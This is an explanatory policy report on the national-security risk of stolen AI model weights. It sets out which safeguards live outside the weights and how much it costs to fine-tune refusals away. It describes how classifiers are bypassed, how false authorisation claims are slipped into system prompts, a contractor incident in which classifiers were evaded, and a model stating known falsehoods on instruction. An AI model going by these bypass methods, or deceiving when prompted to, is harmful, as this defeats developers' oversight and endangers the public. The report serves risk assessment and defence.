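# Stolen or leaked AI model weights as a national-security risk

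## What are model weights, and what is a base model?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers that its training produces. A modern language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey for policymakers, explains that the network makes predictions during training, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little when a prediction is wrong. The architecture is the plan that fixes how many layers there are and how they connect. Weights and architecture together are the model. Anyone who has both, and enough computer chips to run them, can use and alter the model without its developer's consent.

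Most of the companies with the strongest models keep the weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. The American research organisation RAND (2024) singled out the weights as the thing to guard because they condense everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the data, the engineers' improvements to the training method. A rival who wants to reproduce them needs all of that, and Bengio and colleagues put the price of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone with a stolen copy needs much less. RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and in 2024 it estimated the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. (A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.)

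The national-security worry is that a hostile state could hold a copy of a model's weights. This worry is greatest for unreleased models, and above all for a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Judging this risk requires knowing what happens between the first training run and the commercial product, and which of those steps change the weights.

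### One model from start to finish

Leading laboratories publish little about how they train their models. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence publishes nearly everything. Its *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on six models of that name and lets a reader follow one model through every stage. The largest of the six has about 379 billion parameters, the technical name for the weights and a few similar learned numbers.

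Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model's only training objective at this stage was to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages.

The next stage was midtraining. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), developers now use midtraining to build frontier models, though they have published little about it. Midtraining uses the same training objective but different text. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including long documents, worked reasoning and records of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). This stage also increased the amount of text the model can take in at once to 512,000 tokens.

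Post-training then turned the predictor into an assistant in 13.3 days. The team trained five copies of the model by reinforcement learning, each in a different field, such as search or scientific reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a verifier scores the result, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The team merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and finished with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is also part of post-training.

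Each of these stages changes the same set of weights. A stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, which is a saved copy of all the weights. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the sequence as a single optimisation problem that developers solve several times, each time with new data and a new measure of error.

Developers can keep early copies of a model as training continues. The K2 Team published 68 checkpoints of its largest model. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also takes snapshots at various points in training, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A laboratory with a finished, well-behaved product may therefore still have the base model.

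The line between a base model and a finished product has become harder to draw. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and that its data often include text in the form of instructions and responses. The agent records that the K2 Team used in midtraining were already in the finished product's chat format. Pretraining text is also no longer all written by humans. The K2 data included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, as the last model in its comparison trained without output from earlier language models. Since midtraining keeps the pretraining objective, "base model" below means the model after both stages and before post-training. Its training data may well include a good deal of text in which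 an assistant answers a user, even though nobody has yet trained it to be an assistant.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues text. Given a question, it produces whatever might plausibly come next in a document containing that question. It could follow "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" or with a second quiz question, since both are common on web pages. A post-trained model treats the question as a request and answers it.

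*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) gives examples from three small open-weight models, meaning models whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download. One prompt described Clara, a pre-medical student with a part-time job and a heavy course load, and asked for a creative solution to her problem. None of the base models offered one. Qwen3-8B continued with a line about how to entice donors. Llama-3.1-8B added another question, about how Clara might decide what to do. Gemma-3-12B continued as if the prompt came from an exam paper, adding marking rules that gave partial credit for good ideas. Programming prompts that ended with the symbol closing a block of code often produced no output, probably because that symbol often marks the end of a document in the training text.

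The post-trained versions sometimes erred in the opposite direction. When Cheng and colleagues gave them an unfinished sentence to complete, the models sometimes commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted. They had also learned to end their responses. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the base models reached the limit in up to 4.3% of runs, depending on the model and task, compared with at most 0.12% for the post-trained ones.

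Cheng and colleagues report that base models sometimes fail in these ways, so a base model is an unreliable assistant but can still be useful. *Controllable AI* holds that supervised fine-tuning mostly shapes how a model responds and adds little raw ability. That claim does not extend to post-training as a whole, which Bengio and colleagues credit with a growing share of recent gains in model capabilities.

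### From the weights to a product

After post-training, the weights change only if the developer updates the model with further training. Anything else the developer adds is separate from the weights. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both from September 2026, are two products with identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and limits direct access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards, to customers it has vetted.

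One addition is the system prompt, text that the developer places before the user's text each time the model runs. It does not change the weights. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the company's apps use one at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic updates it periodically. These updates do not apply to customers who connect their own software to the model through its application programming interface (API).

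The effect of a system prompt is measurable. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with harmful requests in seven languages. The model did not assist the harm in 94.67% of responses through the API, with no system prompt, and in 99.53% of responses in the consumer app, with a system prompt. Both tests ran without the live product's classifiers and monitoring, so the first figure is a fair measure of how much caution post-training had put into the weights.

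Classifiers are separate AI models, with their own weights, that screen requests or answers and can block them. When Anthropic launched an earlier version, Fable 5, in June 2026, it said that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer any request that a classifier flagged as concerning cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities. The company also began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. Account checks determine who may use the less restricted versions.

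Classifiers, monitoring and account checks don't change the main model's weights. They work because every request passes through computers the developer controls, which also lets the developer shut off access entirely. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch and later restored it, but the suspension would not have stopped a copy of the weights running on someone else's computers.

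### "Before the system prompt"

The phrase "a model before its system prompt" can refer to three different things. The first is a base model, which continues text and has had no refusal training. The second is the finished, post-trained model with the system prompt left off. This model is still an assistant, and when Anthropic tested it through the API, it gave no harmful help in about 95% of cases. The third is a reduced-refusal model, which a laboratory trains or configures to refuse little. Anthropic calls its own "helpful-only". It used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, and it used a helpful-only model to play the attacker when testing the safeguards on Fable 5.1.

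Developers' wording can blur these distinctions. In one passage Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards", but Mythos has the same weights as Fable, and so the same refusal training, and lacks only some of the outer layer. The differences matter considerably to a thief because a base model follows instructions unreliably, a finished model follows them but refuses many harmful ones, and a reduced-refusal model follows them and seldom refuses. The three terms keep these meanings in the rest of this report. An "unreleased model" could be any of the three, because a laboratory may hold all three versions of a model it has never offered to the public.

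### How large is the file?

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. Developers commonly store a parameter as a 16-bit number, which is two bytes. For a model with one trillion parameters,

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes.

The figure of a trillion parameters is illustrative, because the leading laboratories do not publish the sizes of their models. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed, and a table of recent models in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) gives no size for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The same table lists one trillion parameters for Kimi K2.5 and 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek-V4, both open-weight models from China, so a trillion is a realistic order of magnitude for a strong model.

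The largest model in *K2-Horizon* has 379.167 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 758 gigabytes, which matches the size of the published file. The model uses only about 23 billion of those parameters to process any one token, which reduces the computation needed to run it, but the file still has to hold them all. Developers can shrink a file by rounding each parameter to 8 bits or even 4, usually with a small loss of quality. At 8 bits, the trillion-parameter model would take up one terabyte.

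Two terabytes of weights can fit on a portable drive, but they are large compared with a company's other secrets. RAND saw this as an advantage for defenders because the size of the weights makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, whereas an engineer can simply memorise the architecture.

### Theft, leak, unauthorised use and distillation

A thief steals weights by copying the file without authorisation and moving the copy out of the systems that hold it, which security specialists call exfiltration. The thief may be a foreign intelligence service or an employee, and may keep the copy secret. In a leak, the weights reach people the developer did not choose, often the public, for instance when someone with legitimate access posts them online. RAND counted at least one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

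Unauthorised use of a model leaves its weights under the developer's control. Someone uses a stolen password or a false identity to access the model through its normal interface, or finds wording that gets past the safeguards. The answers they obtain may do lasting harm, but the developer can still close the account, tighten a classifier or shut the service down.

Distillation also usually goes through the normal interface. Somebody collects a model's answers and trains another model, the "student", to imitate them. This can be cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to distill Claude and built classifiers to catch them. The developer cannot recall a student once it exists, so the loss is permanent, but the student has only some of the original's abilities and its weights are different.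 The developer still controls the original and can cut off the supply of answers.

When model weights are stolen or leaked, the developer loses control of the copy. It works as well as the original, runs without the developer's servers and can be trained further, and the developer's later corrections won't reach it. Bengio and colleagues call the deliberate release of open weights irreversible, and the same reasoning applies to an unintended release. If one state steals the weights and keeps its copy secret, the developer still has reason to guard the remaining copies against everyone else. Once a model is public, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies.

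## Which safeguards remain when the weights are copied?

A copy of the weights contains only what training put into the model. It does not include the safeguards that the developer runs on its own computers when someone uses the model, which are most of the protections that users of a commercial model encounter.

### Account checks and monitoring

Anthropic checks people and organisations before it gives them access to its less restricted models. When it launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic offered the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies that defend critical software, and planned a separate scheme for biologists. By November it was taking applications through two verification programmes, one for the life sciences and one for cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The permissions granted through these checks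 are attached to accounts and not stored in the weights, so they would not restrict someone running a stolen copy.

Monitoring also stops, because a thief's requests never enter the 30-day record of traffic that Anthropic searches for attacks. The developer can't intervene or learn from the misuse. On the developer's own service, a new jailbreak (a wording that gets a model past its safeguards) tends to show up in the traffic eventually, and the company can respond.

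The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) lists the company's protections against people who want help with known chemical and biological weapons: real-time classifiers, controls on who gets an exemption from them, rewards for reporting flaws, threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. All but the last act on Anthropic's own service and its users, so they do nothing about a stolen copy of the weights.

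### Two products from one set of weights

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much ability a classifier can hide. They have the same weights, and nobody had made Fable worse at hacking. On tests such as exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw), Anthropic found Mythos far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, while Fable scored about the same as Opus. A classifier had recognised the subject of the requests to Fable and the system had passed them to Opus, so the scores were in effect Opus's own. When Anthropic ran cyber tests with the classifiers set to block requests instead of passing them on, Fable made no progress.

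Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5.

Routing software outside the model handles the switch to the weaker model. In the consumer apps, the switch is automatic and the user is notified. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but customers can choose to have Opus answer instead. This software runs on computers that the thief doesn't use. A thief might copy the classifiers too, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to run them or recreate the routing.

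The classifiers did well in tests. Anthropic reports that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a reward programme without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across harmful requests in general. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards such a jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Another outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. These results measure how hard it is to get past a running classifier, so they are a poor guide to the risk from a stolen copy, which can run without one.

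Two of Fable 5's classifiers restrict uses that would particularly interest a rival government. One screens for attempts at distillation. The other screens for requests about building frontier language models, such as how to set up pretraining, spread a training run over many machines, or design AI chips. Anthropic added the second out of concern that Claude might speed up other developers who would build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Neither classifier applies to a copy of the weights. Whoever holds the copy could generate as many answers as their chips allow, train smaller models on them, and use the copied model to work on their own AI programme.

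The arrangement continued after the June models. The 5.1 versions had identical weights, and in November 2026 Anthropic again described Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise writes that the only difference between the two is looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

Developers have good reasons to keep safeguards outside the weights. Fable 5's biology classifier caught too many harmless questions at launch, so Anthropic rewrote the rules for what it should allow, made new training data from them and retrained the classifier without changing the main model. If the restrictions had been built into the weights, Anthropic would have had to retrain the model itself and risk changing something else. The company can also switch off the external restrictions to offer a hospital or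 a security firm the full model. But these safeguards protect only the copy that the developer runs.

Anthropic's June card says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that want biological weapons. It adds that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining those abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think that such states were prioritizing this at the time, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. The comparison is not very reassuring, since the other models may be just as easy to steal.

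### Eleven months with a classifier switched off

A classifier protects only while it is running, and it can be off even when no weights have been stolen. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapon classifiers had not run on one part of its traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this traffic came from platforms where paid contractors talk to Claude models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The article also reports that outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and that many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a fairly unskilled person with bad intentions.

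The cause was a software setting meant for internal use. It switched off the blocking and also the logging of suspicious requests, so nobody reviewing flagged traffic could have noticed that anything was missing. The Next Web also cites a footnote in which Anthropic concedes that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have found a job with one of the vendors.

Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything human users had written in the old transcripts from those months, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to attack the model. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clear misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised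 real-world risk.

That conclusion is plausible for contractors, most of whom had short conversations and were there to earn money, but it doesn't extend to a state that steals a model for a purpose. The search was also possible only because Anthropic still had transcripts of the 133 million exchanges, which it would not have had if they had taken place on a stolen copy.

Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk that its models posed in February from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security specialist's reading of the document, calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade. More important for judging safeguards in general, The Next Web quotes Anthropic as believing that similar problems it doesn't know about have become more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured, because he had expected mistakes at least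 as bad and had not expected the company to publish them. Other developers may have similar gaps that they have not found or not disclosed.

A second incident on the same platforms came closer to theft. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the password that lets software use a model, and ran models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without its blocking classifiers for biology. An outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026, and The Next Web reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes. Closing the access was enough because the contractors had not taken the weights. With a copy on their own machines, they could have kept running the model.

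### The system prompt

Copying the weights does not copy the developer's system prompt, for the same reason that it does not copy the classifiers. Any fixes to the model's behaviour made through that prompt are therefore missing from the copy. In testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that its handling of child safety needed work. The company largely addressed these problems by changing the system prompt of its consumer app, and said that it was working on the model's training for future releases. Someone running the weights alone would get the model without the system prompt changes.

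A thief can also write his own system prompt. Developers train models to give weight to this text because businesses use it to tell the model what job to do, but the model cannot check who wrote it. According to the September system card, Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to state things it knows to be false, when it judges the harm to be low. It also accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. On its own service, Anthropic can catch a false claim of authorisation with a classifier or find it later in the logs. Someone with a private copy can try as many versions as his computing time allows.

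Even before retraining a stolen model, a thief can probably get it to comply with more requests than a customer could when using the same model through the developer's service.

### Refusal training

The effects of refusal training are stored in the weights, so a thief who copies a finished model also copies its tendency to refuse. Removing that tendency takes fine-tuning. Researchers have measured the cost of doing this since 2023, and it was low from the start.

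Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, overcame GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals without access to its weights. They used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service and ten training examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on entirely harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, had the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model because Meta had published them. With one graphics processor and a budget under $200, they reduced its refusal rate to about 1% on two refusal tests, while its scores on two general tests of ability held up. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, removed the safety training from a newer Meta model of the same size in half an hour on a single processor, and from an eight-billion-parameter model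 in a minute.

These are old models, and their developers have since put far more work into safety, but the early results can be explained without assuming a lack of effort. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. It makes the model likely to open with an apology, after which a refusal follows naturally. The knowledge needed for the harmful answer is still in the weights, so fine-tuning only has to change how the model begins.

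In *Illusory Safety* (2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested whether better-protected models did any better. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which has open weights. They used StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests in six categories. Another language model judges whether the tested model refused and, if it didn't, how specific and convincing its help was. Both judgements feed into a harmfulness score.

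Before fine-tuning, the four models refused almost everything, and the highest score was Gemini's 6%. After fine-tuning on at most 5,000 examples each, all four scored above 80% and refused very little. Murphy and colleagues also tried about a dozen ordinary jailbreak prompts for comparison, and most scored much lower. No kind of harmful request was refused every time. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, the R1 model gave seven answers even to the request it refused most often.

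A score of 80% does not mean that the answers would have worked, because the judge rates how specific and convincing an answer is and has limited means of telling whether it is correct. The attack can also damage the model. Murphy and colleagues produced one version of R1 with a score above 93% and a refusal rate of 1.7%, but when they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the quality had dropped badly. They set that version aside and checked by hand that the one they reported typically gave detailed answers. Anyone who fine-tunes a model this way has to make the same check, which takes some skill, but no more than a state programme would have.

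Three of the four models were available only through their developers' interfaces, where the companies could inspect the training data and refuse it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's screening at first hindered the attack. Murphy and colleagues say that a simple filter on the finished models' answers would have stopped it. Someone who holds the weights faces neither obstacle, so the results for the closed models probably overstate how hard the attack would be after a theft.

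In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from open-weight Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. The safety gap between models with and without safeguards grew with size because the larger models had more dangerous knowledge to release.

Nor does size put the cost out of reach. If the $200 that Lermen and colleagues allowed for 70 billion parameters rose in proportion to size, the bill for a model with a trillion parameters would be

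$200 × 1,000 / 70 ≈ $2,900.

This estimate is crude because a model of that size has to be spread over many processors, which takes engineering, and because processors have become faster since 2023. But it would have to be too low by a factor of several hundred before the cost mattered to a government, which needs comparable hardware anyway to run the model.

How dangerous a model becomes when fine-tuning removes its safeguards depends on what it could already do. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used the company's expertise to simulate an attacker. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they describe training the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk.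 On that evidence, publishing the weights was defensible. By the same reasoning, publishing the weights of Mythos 5 would not be, because Anthropic says the model could significantly help well-resourced groups once its safeguards are gone.

Murphy and colleagues recommend that developers judge any model that others can fine-tune by the most dangerous version someone could make of it. This seems the right rule for a stolen model. It also takes developers little extra work to apply, since they already have such versions. Anthropic, for example, lets outside evaluators test its models with and without the training that makes them harmless. A thief who obtained a version without that training, or a base model, would have no refusals to remove.

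### Knowledge the model never acquired

Filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep a model from learning how to do dangerous things, so that fine-tuning has no such knowledge to recover. It is the only safeguard discussed here that even a base model can have.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained some on unfiltered text and others on text from which a filter had removed documents with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The filter searched for suspicious terms, then used a classifier to check the documents it had flagged. This added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions used as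 a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers found no loss on unrelated tests.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models showed substantial resistance to as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. By comparison, fine-tuning on ten examples undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

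For a state, though, 300 million tokens is a small obstacle. A common rule of thumb says that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so this attack required

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, so a single chip would finish the attack in about nine hours. The attack used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training run. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering survives a modest effort, which is more than anyone had shown for other methods, but their experiment doesn't show whether it would survive an effort a thousand times larger.

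Finding 300 million tokens of good text on the dangerous subject may be harder than paying for the computing. A small group without training in biology might not know what to look for, but a government with a weapons programme has specialists, libraries and perhaps secret research results that were never in any model's training data.

A thief may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. A model that can search the internet or a collection of documents will find such information itself. Filtering removes facts but not the ability to reason about them, and that ability is what makes a strong model worth stealing for a user who already has the facts. Filtering therefore protects most against amateurs, who depend on the model for knowledge, and least against experts.

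The method may also work less well on frontier models. A model with a trillion parameters might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, which one with 6.9 billion could not. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen et al., 2025), from Anthropic, reports a more modest result, with a filter that removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge. Some dangerous skills also can't be removed without losing useful ones. Text on how viruses spread between people is a small part of biology, but finding flaws in software is part of being a good programmer, and no developer wants to sell a model that is bad at programming.

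Leading developers filter their training data but disclose little about it. OpenAI reported that it screened gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biological knowledge, using filters it had first built for GPT-4o. Anthropic's system cards list filtering among general data-cleaning methods without specifying what it removes. Whatever Anthropic removed from Mythos 5's data, the finished model could still give specific, usable information about known biological weapons, enough to save even experts substantial time. Someone who stole that model's weights could therefore not expect much of this knowledge to be missing.

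### Training meant to resist tampering

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge in the training data but make it harder to recover from the model. They train the finished model against simulated attackers, adjusting its weights so that later fine-tuning fails to restore the unwanted behaviour. A stolen copy would keep these safeguards. Murphy and colleagues mention a more drastic variant, a "self-destructing" model that works normally until someone fine-tunes it and then loses its abilities.

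Tamirisa, Bharathi, Phan and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known success in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method, TAR, gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model safeguards that withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps in a wide range of simulated attacks, whereas earlier safeguards had failed almost immediately. Rosati and colleagues (2024) had made a similar claim for RepNoise, which is designed to remove the information used in harmful answers from the model's inner layers.

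Both claims weakened when Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiments with small changes for *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). In some cases, shuffling the training data differently or starting from another random number was enough to break a defence that had looked solid. The original tests had covered a narrow set of conditions, and the defences had been trained to withstand those conditions.

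A related family of methods, called unlearning, tries to delete knowledge from a model after training. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) could undo the best available unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. This suggests that unlearning mostly hides knowledge rather than destroying it, and helps explain why the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted fine-tuning for so much longer. Those models had no hidden knowledge to recover, so they had to learn the subject from new text.

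A defence against tampering has to work against every kind of fine-tuning an attacker might try, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. The defender gets one attempt, before the theft, and cannot correct it afterwards, while an attacker with the weights can make unlimited attempts in private, start each from a clean copy, and needs only one to succeed. Raising the attacker's costs from a few hundred dollars to a few million would still matter a good deal if the thief were a criminal group, or if the weights leaked to the public. But no published method has come near that, and a state could afford it. Murphy and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet made safeguards that are robust to fine-tuning, and the tests described here support that conclusion.

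| Safeguard | Where it sits | Does it survive copying? | Evidence on the cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The developer's access systems | No | Nothing to remove |
| Monitoring and logs | The developer's servers | No | Nothing to remove |
| Classifiers | Separate models with their own weights | No | Nothing to remove; Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with some classifiers off |
| System prompt | Text added each time the model runs | No | Nothing to remove; the thief can write another |
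| Refusal training | The model's weights | Yes, in a finished model | Under $200 for 70 billion parameters (Lermen and colleagues); harmfulness scores above 80% on four models (Murphy and colleagues) |
| Filtered pretraining data | Knowledge missing from the weights | Yes, even in a base model | Substantial resistance to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning at 6.9 billion parameters; fails when the prompt supplies the facts (O'Brien and colleagues) |
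| Tamper-resistant training | The model's weights | Yes | Held for hundreds of steps in its developers' tests; failed after small changes to the tests (Qi, Wei and colleagues) |
| Unlearning | The model's weights | Yes | Undone within 16 steps of fine-tuning (Che and colleagues) |

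## Is a base model more or less useful to an attacker than the finished one?

A base model hasn't been trained to refuse requests, so a thief doesn't have to remove that training. This saves only perhaps a few thousand dollars and some skilled work, but the thief gives up everything else that post-training would have added.

Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds to a base model. Some hold that it mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. If they are right, someone who steals the base model has nearly everything and needs only inexpensive further training. Others hold that reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities, especially carrying out long tasks. In that case, the thief would still have to train those abilities into the base model, and may be unable to.

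### Pass@k

Much of the dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves each of them in 5% of its attempts. After training, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Averaged over the two problems, the scores are:

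- pass@1: 5% for the base model, and (90% + 0%) / 2 = 45% for the trained one;
- pass@100: 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99% for the base model, and (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50% for the trained one.

The trained model is nine times better than the base model with one attempt but half as good with a hundred. Researchers don't know p, the chance that a single answer is correct, so they draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts as 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

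### The case that training only brings abilities out

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of crossover in real models. It compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt, but the earlier versions overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B on a set of olympiad-level problems, training raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 28.3% and lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23.

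Lucky guesses could explain some of this, since a model that guesses often enough will hit a numerical answer by accident. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a school mathematics set. The base model had correctly answered 25 of these problems, and for 24 it had produced at least one sound line of reasoning. They concluded that further training makes a model find solutions more reliably but does not enable it to solve new problems, and leaves it unable to solve some that it could solve before.

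Later work supports part of this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got right only after training. Given up to 64 tries, the model could solve all 29 even before training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the solutions lost in training to problems the base model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before a right one turns up.

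### The replies

A model can gain abilities during training even as its pass@256 falls, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Training typically gives the model eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt is probably near 1/8, and pass@256 is then 1 − (7/8)^256, which is within about one part in 10^15 of 1. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of approaches the model tries. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a larger number were no longer solved. When they trained only on problems with no success so far, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

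Other replies use tasks that pretraining had hardly covered. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used staged reinforcement learning to bring a model to 100% on a family of synthetic puzzles on which it had never fully succeeded in 128 attempts. It also credits ProRL, an earlier method, with extending what a model could solve on letter puzzles where the base model was weak. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains at pass@128 only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do.

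The second condition matters because the algorithm has nothing to reward if the model never produces a correct solution. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) showed this with three small models. Versions that performed every step of a task reliably could still fail to learn the whole task if no complete solution turned up during training. A modest number of worked examples was enough to start the learning.

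These results are reasonably consistent. Reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable on ordinary mathematics, which the web covers thoroughly, but it can add new abilities on unfamiliar tasks if someone chooses the training problems well.

### Why long tasks are different

On long tasks, reliability becomes hard to distinguish from ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of success shrinks exponentially as a chain of reasoning grows. If a task has 50 steps and any error is fatal, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 99% per step, the figure is 61%. With 500 steps, the 90% model succeeds about once in 10^23 attempts, so extra attempts don't help. Training that raises per-step accuracy can therefore make a long task possible even if it teaches the model no new kind of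 step.

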